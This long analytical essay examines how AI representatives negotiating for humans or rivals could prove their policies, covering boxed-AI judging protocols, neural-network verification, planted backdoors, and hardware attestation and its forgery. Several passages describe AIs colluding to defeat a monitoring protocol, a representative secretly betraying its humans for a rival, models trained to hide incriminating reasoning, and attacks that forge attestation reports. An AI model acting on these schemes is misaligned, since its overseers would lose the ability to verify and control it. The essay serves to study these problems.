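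Correct judgments raise an AI's reputation and incorrect ones lower it. An AI leaves its box if its own reputation is high and several other AIs with high reputations have accepted its proof. If the others confirm that it hid a message in a submission, the humans terminate it.

Humans don't take part in the judging, because they may not understand the proofs and the AIs might trick them. To decide which judgments are correct, the protocol finds the largest group of AIs that usually agree with one another and takes that group's majority vote as the truth. Negozio compares this to a professor who separates students who say a flat tyre made them miss an exam, then asks each of them which tyre it was. Honest students will give the same answer, while liars who haven't agreed on a story probably won't.

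A theorem supports this. It assumes that at least two AIs are honest and that each honest AI judges every item correctly except for independent random errors. If each errs 10% of the time, two honest AIs agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. The theorem also assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees on each item with probability 50%. With ten AIs, 200 items and a cut-off of 66% agreement, its formula gives a chance of about 99% or more of identifying exactly the honest AIs.

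The argument depends almost entirely on its assumption about dishonest AIs, which leaves out the most dangerous ones. An AI that judged honestly until the one case that mattered to it would agree with the honest AIs about as often as they agree with each other, so it would count as honest. AIs that always reported the opposite of what they believed would agree with one another nearly all the time. If six of the ten AIs did this, they would form the largest group, and their verdicts would count as the truth.

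Negozio relies on isolation to prevent this, on the grounds that AIs can't coordinate on a lie without communicating. But FairBots coordinate without exchanging messages, because each can reason about the other's code, and the descriptions attached to the proofs might reveal enough for AIs to do the same. The protocol starts each AI without a large memory so that it can't simulate the others, but an AI can prove things about another program without running it. If Yudkowsky is right that superintelligences could form a coalition by modelling one another, keeping them in separate boxes may not stop them.

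The AIs also have to agree on what "alignment" means. Negozio takes the meaning from ordinary human usage and conjectures that agents' opinions converge on the truth as they become more intelligent. Negozio argues that isolated AIs could agree only on the true definition because there are endless false ones. But they could also agree on a false definition that is easy to think of, such as "obeys whoever built it". The proposal also assumes that superintelligences can align themselves, and it doesn't explain how to make them different enough or how to build the boxes that isolate them. Negozio acknowledges that keeping many superintelligences increases the risk that at least one escapes.

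Even if the protocol worked, it would mainly help the principals check whether their representative served them. A rival that wanted staples would learn from the certificate that the representative served humanity, but would still have to find out whether the representative kept its promises.

### Rivals that would prefer a traitor

A rival may still want to know the representative's values, because it could profit if they differ from humanity's. Suppose an honest deal would give half the universe to humanity and half to the rival. A representative that secretly wanted paperclips could offer the rival three-quarters in return for help cutting out the humans, and keep a quarter for itself. Both would gain, since the honest deal would have produced no paperclips. This doesn't contradict the case of the two candidates that both ran DUPOC, because a representative that would make or accept such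 an offer has a different policy from one that wouldn't. But a rival that could read the representative's goals would know whether a bribe was worth trying, without risking alerting the humans by asking.

The used-car salesman example suggests that an AI's betrayal of its makers need not make a rival distrust it. If the rival can read the AI's policy towards superintelligences, it learns little more from how the AI treats parties who can't read that policy. Soares also doubts that other superintelligences would refuse on principle to deal with an AI that had cheated humans. Even if some did, he thinks their trade would probably be worth less to the AI than the half of the universe it had gained.

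The practical drawback of a traitor for the rival is that humans who doubt their AI's loyalty are more likely to shut it down or overrule it while they are still in control. In the calculation above, their doubts would raise *o*, and the rival cooperates only while *o* is below 2/3. A rival that expects humans to stay in control for a long time therefore benefits if they can verify that their representative is aligned, because they will then interfere with it less. A traitor would be more useful to a rival that expects humans to lose control soon.

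## Reading a policy from a neural network, or building one that can be read

The theorems about program games concern programs that fit on a page. In a note on the forum LessWrong, Marcellino objected that a superintelligence's "source code" will probably be a neural network. Formal methods may not work on a network, so it isn't clear that anyone could compute the necessary proofs in a reasonable time. A commenter replied that superintelligences late in an intelligence explosion, in which AIs design ever better AIs, might no longer be neural networks.

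That may be right, but it doesn't help a representative that has to negotiate before then. Its designers can try to make the network itself easier to read, or let it act through a simpler program they have written for others to read.

### What a rival can do with the weights

A network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and its *architecture* is the fixed pattern of calculations that uses them. Together they determine the network's output on every input, so a rival that has both has the source code in the sense that a program game requires.

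The rival can run the network on any input and see its exact output. It can also pause the calculation partway through, change some of the intermediate values and continue, which it couldn't do with an AI it could only negotiate with. But each run shows what the network does on only one input. A network that reads 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs. To learn that the network never betrays a cooperator, the rival has to prove how it behaves on enormous sets of inputs without running them one at a time.

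### How far network verification has got

An annual competition measures how well software can verify properties of neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. A typical property is *local robustness*, which means that no change up to a given small size makes the network label a particular image differently.

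The best tools start with a range for each input and calculate, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's output. If the final ranges rule out a wrong label, the proof is complete. If they are too wide to rule one out, the tool splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a certain neuron is active, and repeats the calculation for each.

The winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up solved 3,108, and its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

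These scores are weak evidence about a representative, because the networks are much smaller and most of the properties much narrower than those a rival would care about. The teams that entered the tools also chose the main track's problems by vote. One set of problems uses transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, but its proposers deliberately kept them shallow and narrow. They have two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, and the property concerns changes of at most 1/255 in each pixel value. The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights, whereas large language models have hundreds of billions. Claims about every possible state of a system, which are closer to what a rival wants, appear mainly in a set of control problems whose networks have a few thousand weights and two to six inputs.

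The tools can fail even on small networks. For another set of problems, researchers trained six image classifiers specifically to make robustness easier to prove. They gave the winning tool up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties. It ran out of time on 2,994, and on one network it failed to settle 14% of the properties.

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that any verification method will always be fast. One of the competition's problem sets consists of logic puzzles converted into networks with a single hidden layer. Each network can produce a certain output only if its puzzle has a solution. The puzzles are 3-SAT problems. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every 3-SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A tool that could quickly verify any network could also quickly solve all of these puzzles. Fast proofs may still be possible for networks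 designed to be easy to verify.

A rival would also want a proof that it could check for itself. The organisers list such proofs as a longer-term goal, so for now a tool can report that a property holds without having to supply one. One of the better tools, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

Language models are harder still to verify because they assign a probability to every possible reply, so a proof has to cover even replies that sampling would almost never produce. According to *BEAVER* (2025), researchers generally consider sound verification infeasible for models of this size. It instead checks every reply whose probability exceeds a chosen tolerance. The rarer replies go unchecked, and when replies are long, these may together make up most of the total probability. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes relating transformers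 to automata, simple abstract machines that mathematicians understand much better. A rival could use a translation into an automaton only if it were faithful and the automaton were small enough to analyse.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

The tools in the competition mostly work from a network's structure and weights, without using an explanation of how it solves its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. A computer can try all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and doing so counts as a proof. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

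Gross and colleagues then worked out how the networks do it. Reverse-engineering the algorithm a network has learned is called *mechanistic interpretability*. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest number usually dominates. The network then copies what it attends to.

With this knowledge, a proof can skip most of the inputs. For example, Gross and colleagues showed that if a network is right on certain sequences containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. Further shortcuts group many of these sequences and assume the worst case for each group. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

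| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Group these sequences and assume the worst of each group | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third cuts the computation by another factor of 16 and loses 25 points. Proofs of similar length tended to give better guarantees when their simplified picture of the network was more accurate. Gross and colleagues had the most trouble shortening the parts of the proof about components they didn't fully understand.

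*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a verifier program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of the network, and returns a guaranteed worst-case bound on the network's performance. A bad explanation can weaken the bound but can't make it false. A representative could therefore explain its own workings to a rival that didn't trust it, and the rival could check how much the explanation proved.

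Later work extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn to combine the elements of a group, such as the rotations of a solid. It argues that earlier explanations don't fully account for what these networks do, and it presents a new one. It turns both the new and earlier explanations into proofs, and the new one gives shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers as on a clock face. Earlier researchers had described the algorithm but treated one type of layer as a black box. This paper explains that layer and backs the explanation with a formal proof.

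All of these networks are tiny, and Gross and colleagues identified an obstacle that gets worse with size. Any explanation of a network leaves out small irregularities that look like noise. In practice they mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination unless someone can show that it doesn't occur. If each layer could at worst double an error, 50 layers could multiply it by about 10¹⁵. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up, and they suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens. That would be reasonable for a network that nobody has tampered with, but a rival would be assuming that nobody had planted anything in the noise, which is part of what it needs to find out.

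A guarantee about average accuracy also isn't what a rival most wants, because a treacherous representative needs to misbehave on only one input, the one it receives when betrayal would benefit it. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows the network to be wrong on up to about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, though it is actually wrong on about 13,000.

### Behaviour that the weights can hide

Someone could put such an exception in a network deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to approve or reject loans. The company plants a *backdoor* that lets it use a secret key to alter any application slightly, perhaps by changing the last digits of the amount requested, so that the network approves it. On ordinary applications, the network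 performs as well as one without a backdoor.

One of their constructions works for any network and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered network changes its answer if small details of the input contain a valid signature. Someone who can only run the network can't feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. But a rival with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

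Their other result holds even against someone who has the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. No efficient algorithm can then tell the network from an honestly trained one. Greater intelligence would help a rival only if it led to a fast way of solving certain mathematical problems that cryptographers believe, but haven't proved, to be hard, such as problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

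Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for only two simple kinds of learner, the random Fourier features method and networks with one hidden layer of random weights. They leave open whether the same is possible for other popular training methods, including those behind modern language models. Still, the result refutes the general claim that a sufficiently capable reader with access to a network's weights can find anything in it.

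For a representative, the equivalent would be a phrase, known only to its principals, that made it defect. They could hide the phrase in an ordinary message once the rival had committed itself. This would let the principals deviate undetectably, as described earlier, and a rival that suspected this would have no reason to cooperate.

The rival has some defences, but they require it to do more than read the finished network. Since the tampering is in the random numbers, the two sides could generate them together using a cryptographic protocol for fair coin tosses. The principals would then prove that they had trained the network as agreed. This works only if both sides agree on the training method and the data. Goldwasser and colleagues think the problem is much harder when one side contributes its own expertise, and they leave that case unsolved. Adding random noise to the representative's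 inputs might disrupt a secret phrase, but the rival would need to know roughly how large a change to the input triggers the backdoor. Training the network a little more doesn't reliably help, because the signature backdoor can be made to survive it.

### Partial explanations of large models

Nobody can explain a frontier model as completely as Gross and colleagues explained theirs. Interpretability researchers can often find patterns of internal activity that accompany a concept, and can strengthen or suppress a pattern to see how the model's behaviour changes. A rival with the weights could repeat these measurements, so it could use them as attestation without trusting the representative's designers.

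These measurements can establish only a limited amount, however. A mechanism that makes the AI keep its promises in the situations tested may exist alongside another that makes it break them elsewhere. Designers who know which measurements the rival will make can also train the network to pass them. Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. This is much easier to read than weights, but training that rewards acceptable-looking reasoning can teach a model to leave out the incriminating parts.

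DUPOC requires a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and the best current evidence about a large network falls well short of that. Such evidence might satisfy a more tolerant rival, as in the experiments with partial transparency. But that rival would need to know roughly how often its readings are wrong, and an error rate measured on honest networks may not apply to a network designed to deceive it.

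### A delegate built to be read

The opaque AI could write a short program, a *delegate*, to make the final decision in the game on its behalf. The rival would do the same, and each delegate would examine the other. The rival then wouldn't need to understand the AI behind the delegate. In principle, even humans could take part this way, since their brains wouldn't have to be readable.

The delegates could also meet in a sealed environment that reveals only their final decision. Neither side would then have to expose everything it knows, which letting a rival simulate it might require.

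AI progress is making this approach more practical. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), an essay on proving software correct, argues that the frontier models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. Writing detailed proofs used to be the main burden, but a language model can now propose them for a proof assistant to check. According to the essay, this takes a lot of computing power, but superintelligences dividing a galaxy would presumably have enough.

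A very simple delegate, such as DUPOC, can decide whether to accept a fixed deal, but it can't run a galaxy. A neural network could do that, with the delegate acting as a gate. The network proposes actions, and the delegate carries out only those allowed by a short set of rules, such as a ban on sending ships across an agreed border. A proof about the delegate then holds whatever the network proposes, so the network can remain opaque. The rules still have to define the border correctly, and the delegate has to know where the ships are. The gate also restrains only the equipment it controls.

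### What binds the author to its delegate

A proof that the delegate cooperates doesn't show what its author will do next. One critic of the idea pointed out that a superintelligence could send a sincere delegate that knew nothing of its author's plans, let it win as many concessions as possible, and then ignore the agreement. The delegate would pass every inspection because it would not know about the deception.

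A defender replied that discussing a negotiating procedure presupposes that both sides will respect its outcome. If they might not, that is another conflict they would both gain by settling. This explains why each side would want to be bound, but not how they could be. The rules of a program game bind the players, but outside the game someone has to bind them physically.

How hard that is depends on what the author promises. If it promises to hand over a store of fuel, the delegate only has to control the fuel, and nobody must be able to take it back. If the author promises not to attack, the delegate has to control everything the author could attack with, including weapons it hasn't built yet. An author that gave up that much would hardly be using a delegate any more, because the delegate would have replaced it. (Showing that the program in control is the one the rival examined is a separate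 problem; see "Proving that the disclosed system is the one that runs".)

A readable representative likewise doesn't bind humans who can overrule it.

### Building a successor together

If a delegate has to replace its author anyway, the two sides could design one successor for both. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared this to companies choosing between trading and merging. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates others, because the people who run the merged company may not serve its owners' interests. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to act for both. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* likewise expects AIs to cooperate more easily and on a larger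 scale than humans, for example by merging.

If the two AIs build the successor under joint supervision and gradually hand over their power, as described earlier, they can then shut themselves down. Neither has to prove anything about its own mind, because their intentions no longer matter once they have no resources.

But each side has to be sure that the other has given everything up. A program can hide a copy of itself and a stock of resources elsewhere, and inspecting the successor's code wouldn't reveal either. If the successor were a neural network, both sides would also have to control its training, because a side that trained it alone might plant a backdoor. Or they could build the successor from ordinary code with proofs, if ordinary code is capable enough.

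It might be impossible to write the successor's goals as a utility function. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, observed that two rational AIs may be unable to agree on a merged AI that is rational by the usual standard, but able to agree on one that isn't.

For example, suppose there is one star that the two sides can't divide, and each values it at 1. Both might accept a successor that tosses a fair coin for it. But an AI that maximises expected value would value the toss at the average of its two outcomes, which is never more than the value of the better one. It would toss the coin only if it valued both outcomes equally, and even then it would be just as willing to give the star to one side without a toss. The two sides therefore need a successor that is obliged to toss the coin. To check this, each side has to read the successor's decision procedure, because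 a list of how much the successor values each outcome wouldn't contain the obligation.

### Language models that read and write strategies

Language models can already write and read simple delegates. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) begins with a reading test called SPARC, which uses 239 programs that people wrote for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model reads a program's code and predicts whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To prevent models from relying on helpful names, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested them on versions with the comments and class names removed, and on versions with every name replaced by a meaningless string.

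The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The first two models are designed to reason before answering, and the researchers prompted the other three to do so.

| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
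| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

These models are all more than a year old, so current models could probably score much higher. Even so, nearly all of these scores would be high enough to make cooperation worthwhile under the first section's payoff table, if errors were equally common for cooperative and uncooperative programs. A reader that is right 88% of the time and acts on its prediction cooperates with 88% of cooperators and 12% of defectors. That gap of 0.76 is well above the required 1/3, which corresponds to an accuracy of two-thirds. Only Qwen 2.5's 65.6% on scrambled code falls short.

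But these programs weren't written to fool a language model. The test also covers only how a program treats an unconditional cooperator, which isn't quite what a rival needs to know. PrudentBot would fail because it defects against unconditional cooperators, and a program that always cooperates would pass even though it is easy to exploit. Models were less accurate on programs that use randomness, as the simulation-based programs do.

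In the next experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, two agents each wrote a Python program that could read the opponent's current code, and the programs played ten rounds. Each agent saw its opponent's last program before writing its next one. Some agents were instructed only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

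A second language model, GPT-4o, classified the agents' strategies, which varied with their instructions. The cooperative agents mostly defended themselves against exploitation, while the deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to write misleading code with any frequency. The deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones moderately but didn't substantially outperform their opponents overall.

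The programs read each other's code much less after the first stage. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents dropped the code that analysed opponents and switched to simple rules like tit for tat, which respond to past moves. That makes sense when players can punish a betrayal in the next round. A representative facing a single decisive exchange would have no past moves to rely on, so we can learn less about its situation from this experiment than we might expect given that the programs could read each other's source code.

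Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types would spread in a population where higher-earning types became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a game where players move around a grid and collect coins, sometimes at the other player's expense, the plain payoff maximisers always took over.

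The experiments assume perfect transparency and include no formal proofs. They also avoid the problem of binding each agent to its program, because the experimenters ran whatever program it submitted.

### Treating the parameters as the program

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) drops the readable program and lets each player's choice depend directly on the other's parameters. In its simplest model, each player chooses one number, θ (theta), between −*B* and *B*. A player cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where θ₁ is its own number and θ₂ is its opponent's. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The *coupling* γ (gamma) measures how strongly each player responds to the other's number, and if it is 0, neither responds.

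Suppose both numbers start at 0 and each player adjusts its own in small steps to raise its own payoff. In the first section's payoff table, a player gains 3 when the other cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating. Raising its number slightly increases its own probability of cooperating, and increases its opponent's by γ times as much. This raises its payoff if 3γ is greater than 1. Todorov and colleagues derive a general formula for this threshold, and for these payoffs it gives γ = 1/3, the same value as the gap in the first section.

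The threshold gives only the direction in which the players start to move. With γ = 0.5 and *B* = 5, if both players reach 5, they cooperate almost every time and get about 2 each, and a small step down would lower a player's payoff. But a player that jumped straight to −5 would get 2.7, because it would cooperate only 8% of the time while its opponent still cooperated 92% of the time. Systems that learn by small steps could therefore settle into cooperation that a rival able to choose its parameters freely would break. Todorov and colleagues give a separate test for whether the cooperative outcome is an equilibrium, and show that the outcome can fail this test when the coupling is too weak.

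They also used a small neural network to determine how the players respond to each other, and trained it along with the players' parameters. The players learned to cooperate when training started with strong coupling, but not reliably when it started with none, even though the network could represent cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues had the same kind of problem with networks that were given only a measure of how similar they were to each other. Designers of a representative therefore can't count on ordinary training to make it respond to what it reads in a rival, and may have to build in that response from the start.

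## Proving that the disclosed system is the one that runs

Because software is easy to copy, an AI could build trust in a way people can't, by giving the other side a copy of itself to inspect for as long as it liked. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gave this as a reason for optimism, and a reader asked how anyone would know that the copy was genuine. One of the three replied that the question was important and that none of the papers they knew on open-source game theory discussed it. They had assumed that AGIs might find practical solutions people can't anticipate, but said that AGIs might just as well find new ways to deceive each other, and that they didn't know which ability would be stronger.

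Game theorists can skip this question because the rules of a program game guarantee that the disclosed code is the code that runs. Without such a rule, principals could disclose DUPOC's code and run a defector undetected, so mutual defection would be the only pure equilibrium.

In principle, the rival could work out which program a machine is running by attaching instruments to the processor, recording its signals and reconstructing the program from them. This is conceivable for one small processor in a sealed room, but a large AI may run on 100,000 chips, and the humans would have to let the rival attach instruments to all of them. The usual alternative is *remote attestation*, in which the chip supplies evidence of what it has loaded.

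### A signed report from the chip

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out the standard architecture. Many server processors can create a *trusted execution environment*, a region that isolates a program and its data even from the machine's operating system. Suppose the representative runs in one. Attestation then works as follows:

1. As the program loads, the chip computes a *hash* of its code and settings. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash.
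2. The rival sends a *nonce*, an unpredictable number that it has never used before.
3. The chip puts the hash and the nonce into a report and signs it with a secret key. The chip's maker has issued a certificate vouching for that key.
4. The rival checks the signature, the certificate and the nonce. It then compares the hash with the one it calculated from the code that the humans disclosed.

The nonce stops the principals from replaying an old report signed while the chip was running the disclosed code. If everything matches, and the chip is sound, the rival knows that the chip loaded exactly the disclosed code. For a neural network, the hash has to cover the weights too, because otherwise the same small program could load an honest network or a treacherous one and the report would look the same.

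An attestation report can also link a program's response to the input it received. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a procedure in which the attested program adds a hash of its input and its response to the report. A rival could then confirm that the disclosed program was given a particular draft treaty and agreed to it.

Real machines load software in layers. A permanent piece of code measures the program that starts the machine, which measures the operating system, which can measure the application. If one layer is corrupt, its measurements of the layers above can't be trusted. In a system with many parts, each part can produce its own evidence, and a lead component can collect it. A representative running on thousands of chips would need a similar arrangement, and the rival would have to check the evidence from every chip that could affect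 a decision.

### What a valid report leaves open

A rival can't tell from a matching hash what the code will do (see "Reading a policy from a neural network, or building one that can be read"). The hash is also useless to a rival that has never seen the code. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a solution for owners who want to keep their code secret. An auditor inspects the code, and attestation ties the audit to the code's hash. Anyone who later receives a report with that hash knows that the report concerns the audited code.

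If the system being audited is a representative, the auditor could be a program that both sides had agreed on. It would run in a protected environment and release only the hash and a verdict, such as "cooperates with DUPOC". The rival would learn about the policy without getting a working copy of the representative.

Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine's state can also change immediately after it produces its evidence. The nonce shows that the chip signed the report recently, but the chip may have measured the code much earlier. Frequent challenges narrow the gap for a program that stays fixed, but if the representative learns, the hash identifies only the program it started as.

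The rival also needs to know that the machine it is talking to is the one that was attested. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can divert the connection so that a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. A rival could therefore hold a genuine report about an honest representative while negotiating with a different representative.

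### A chip in the other side's hands

All of this depends on the chip measuring correctly and keeping its key secret. No lower layer can check the chip, so the rival has to trust whoever vouches for it, usually the manufacturer. Engineers call such a component a *root of trust*. A manufacturer that worked for the humans could keep a copy of the key and sign whatever it liked, without having to break into anything.

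A neutral manufacturer wouldn't be enough. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes various attacks possible, so people may reasonably trust a device on their own premises but not one that somebody else owns. The representative's chips would normally be on the humans' premises.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) carried out such an attack with a device that cost less than $1,000 to build. The device observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract signing keys from Intel machines with fully trusted attestation status, which let them sign reports for programs running without any protection. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own.

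*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces this attack and another from 2025, Battering RAM, to a shared weakness in how server chips encrypt memory, which only new hardware can fix. A newer attack, DDRop, needs brief physical access, existing control of the server's software and a part costing under $200. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, it too lets an attacker forge attestation on Intel's system, though its effect on AMD's is more limited.

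The manufacturers didn't dispute the findings. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for the same reason. AMD did issue firmware updates for a flaw that attackers could exploit through software alone. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how that flaw allowed a malicious cloud company to forge reports.

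The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a business that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the company's guards keep attackers away from the machines. But Chuang and colleagues found that many applications, particularly in cryptocurrency, use these chips so that nobody has to trust the operator. A rival would be in the same position as the users of those applications, because it suspects the people guarding the representative's chips.

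Still, the attacks broke commercial products that weren't designed to withstand attacks by their owners, and a chip built for that purpose might do much better. An earlier generation of Intel's technology, made for personal computers, encrypted memory in a way that resisted the 2025 attacks. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel adopted the weaker encryption when it expanded protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A large neural network needs that much memory but a short delegate doesn't, which is another reason to let a small program make the final decision.

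How sure does the rival have to be? Betrayal pays the principals more than keeping the deal, so the rival should expect them to forge a report if they can. Let *f* be the probability that they can. With the first section's payoffs, the limit is the same as for a human override, and the rival should cooperate as long as *f* is below 2/3. But suppose that betrayal costs the rival 100 instead of 1, because it would be destroyed. If it cooperates, it then expects

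2(1 − *f*) − 100*f* = 2 − 102*f*,

and it should cooperate only if *f* is below about 2%. No one could put the risk that low for today's chips in a suspected adversary's building.

### Building the chip together

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how rival states might trust the same chip. They could examine an existing design, collaborate on a new one, or use redundant or adversarial designs. They could also oversee production. For redundancy, each side might supply its own chip and accept a report only if both chips signed it. To forge a report, a side would then have to defeat the other side's chip as well as its own.

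The factory may not have followed the agreed design. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a survey by Ilhan and others of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture. The survey concludes that no single technique is enough against a highly capable adversary. The adversary might hide something in a part of the design bought from another company, alter the material of a few transistors, or swap a piece of silicon during packaging, and no software update could repair any of these.

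Testing a random sample would catch widespread tampering. If an adversary altered 0.1% of a very large batch, testing 3,200 chips would find at least one altered chip about 96% of the time, provided the tests worked. But an adversary may need to alter only one chip. If that chip were in a batch of 100,000, testing 3,200 would find it 3.2% of the time. A 50% chance of finding it would require testing half the batch, and if the tests were destructive, all of those chips would be lost.

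The rival would do better to choose at random which chip runs the delegate, and to accept reports only from that chip. If the humans altered one chip in a batch of 100,000, the rival would have a one-in-100,000 chance of choosing it. If they altered half the batch, the chance would be even, but testing ten other chips would expose them about 99.9% of the time. This works only if tests can reliably recognise an altered chip, which the survey doubts. The two sides would also have to guard the chosen chip from then on.

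Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that data centre inspections can often substitute for technical methods that aren't yet feasible. After the 2025 attacks, some operators also began checking that machines were in secure cloud facilities. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter version in which users approve individual processors at known locations.

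The humans could forge reports if the machine were on their premises, while the rival could tamper with it or extract its secrets if it were on the rival's. If both sides guarded the site, neither would have sole possession. But a superintelligence might notice weaknesses that human guards would miss, so the humans would probably need their own AI to protect the machine it runs on.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

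Cryptography offers a way to check a computation without trusting the hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, the humans could show that a particular neural network produced a particular output from a particular input, and still keep its weights secret. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the main steps:

1. The *prover*, the side running the network, publishes a *commitment*. This is a short fingerprint of the weights that prevents it from changing them later.
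2. It rewrites the network's calculations as equations in exact arithmetic, usually with whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime, as hours do on a clock.
3. Most of the work in a network consists of long sums. In a procedure called *sumcheck*, the verifier sends random challenges, each of which halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a false total almost certainly fails.
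4. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table fixed in advance.

Checking a proof usually takes between milliseconds and seconds. Producing one takes far longer than running the network, mainly because the proof must account for every intermediate value and uses numbers of 31 to about 256 bits, whereas AI chips are fast because they use numbers of 8 or 16 bits. Proving one *fine-tuning* step (a small round of further training) for a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, so a single processor can do it only by working through the layers in turn.

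Xia and colleagues collected published overheads for systems including DeepProve, zkLLM, VeriLoRA and Attestable. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes another system, which audits whether a trained model reaches a claimed level of performance. Its developers found that proving time rose only 8.3-fold when the number of weights rose 104-fold. The figures in the table are only roughly comparable because the systems ran on different hardware at different security levels.

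| System | Weights in the model | What the proof covers | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | 270 million | a whole generated reply | 0.7 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | one pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | certain operations in one pass over 512 tokens | 131 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | one fine-tuning step | 122 to 249 seconds |
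| Attestable | 31 billion | generated text | 0.02 seconds per token |

VeriLoRA's proof takes about a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning step. Attestable's figure is about 20 times better per token than zkLLM's, for a model more than twice as large, but it comes from a vendor's blog post that hasn't been peer-reviewed.

Estimates of proving time go out of date quickly. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation that zkLLM would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply, which assumes a separate proof for each token. Newer systems prove a whole reply at once, and at zkLLM's speed for one long pass, 2,000 tokens would take about 13 minutes.

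The proving time might be acceptable for a representative. If it grew in proportion to a model's size, zkLLM's method would take about 17 hours to prove one pass of a model with a trillion weights. That is far too slow for a chatbot, but it would hardly delay a settlement over a galaxy. Proving a long deliberation of a billion tokens at the same rate would take more than 900 years on one processor, or about five weeks on 10,000. But if a short delegate makes the decision, the humans need to prove only the delegate's run.

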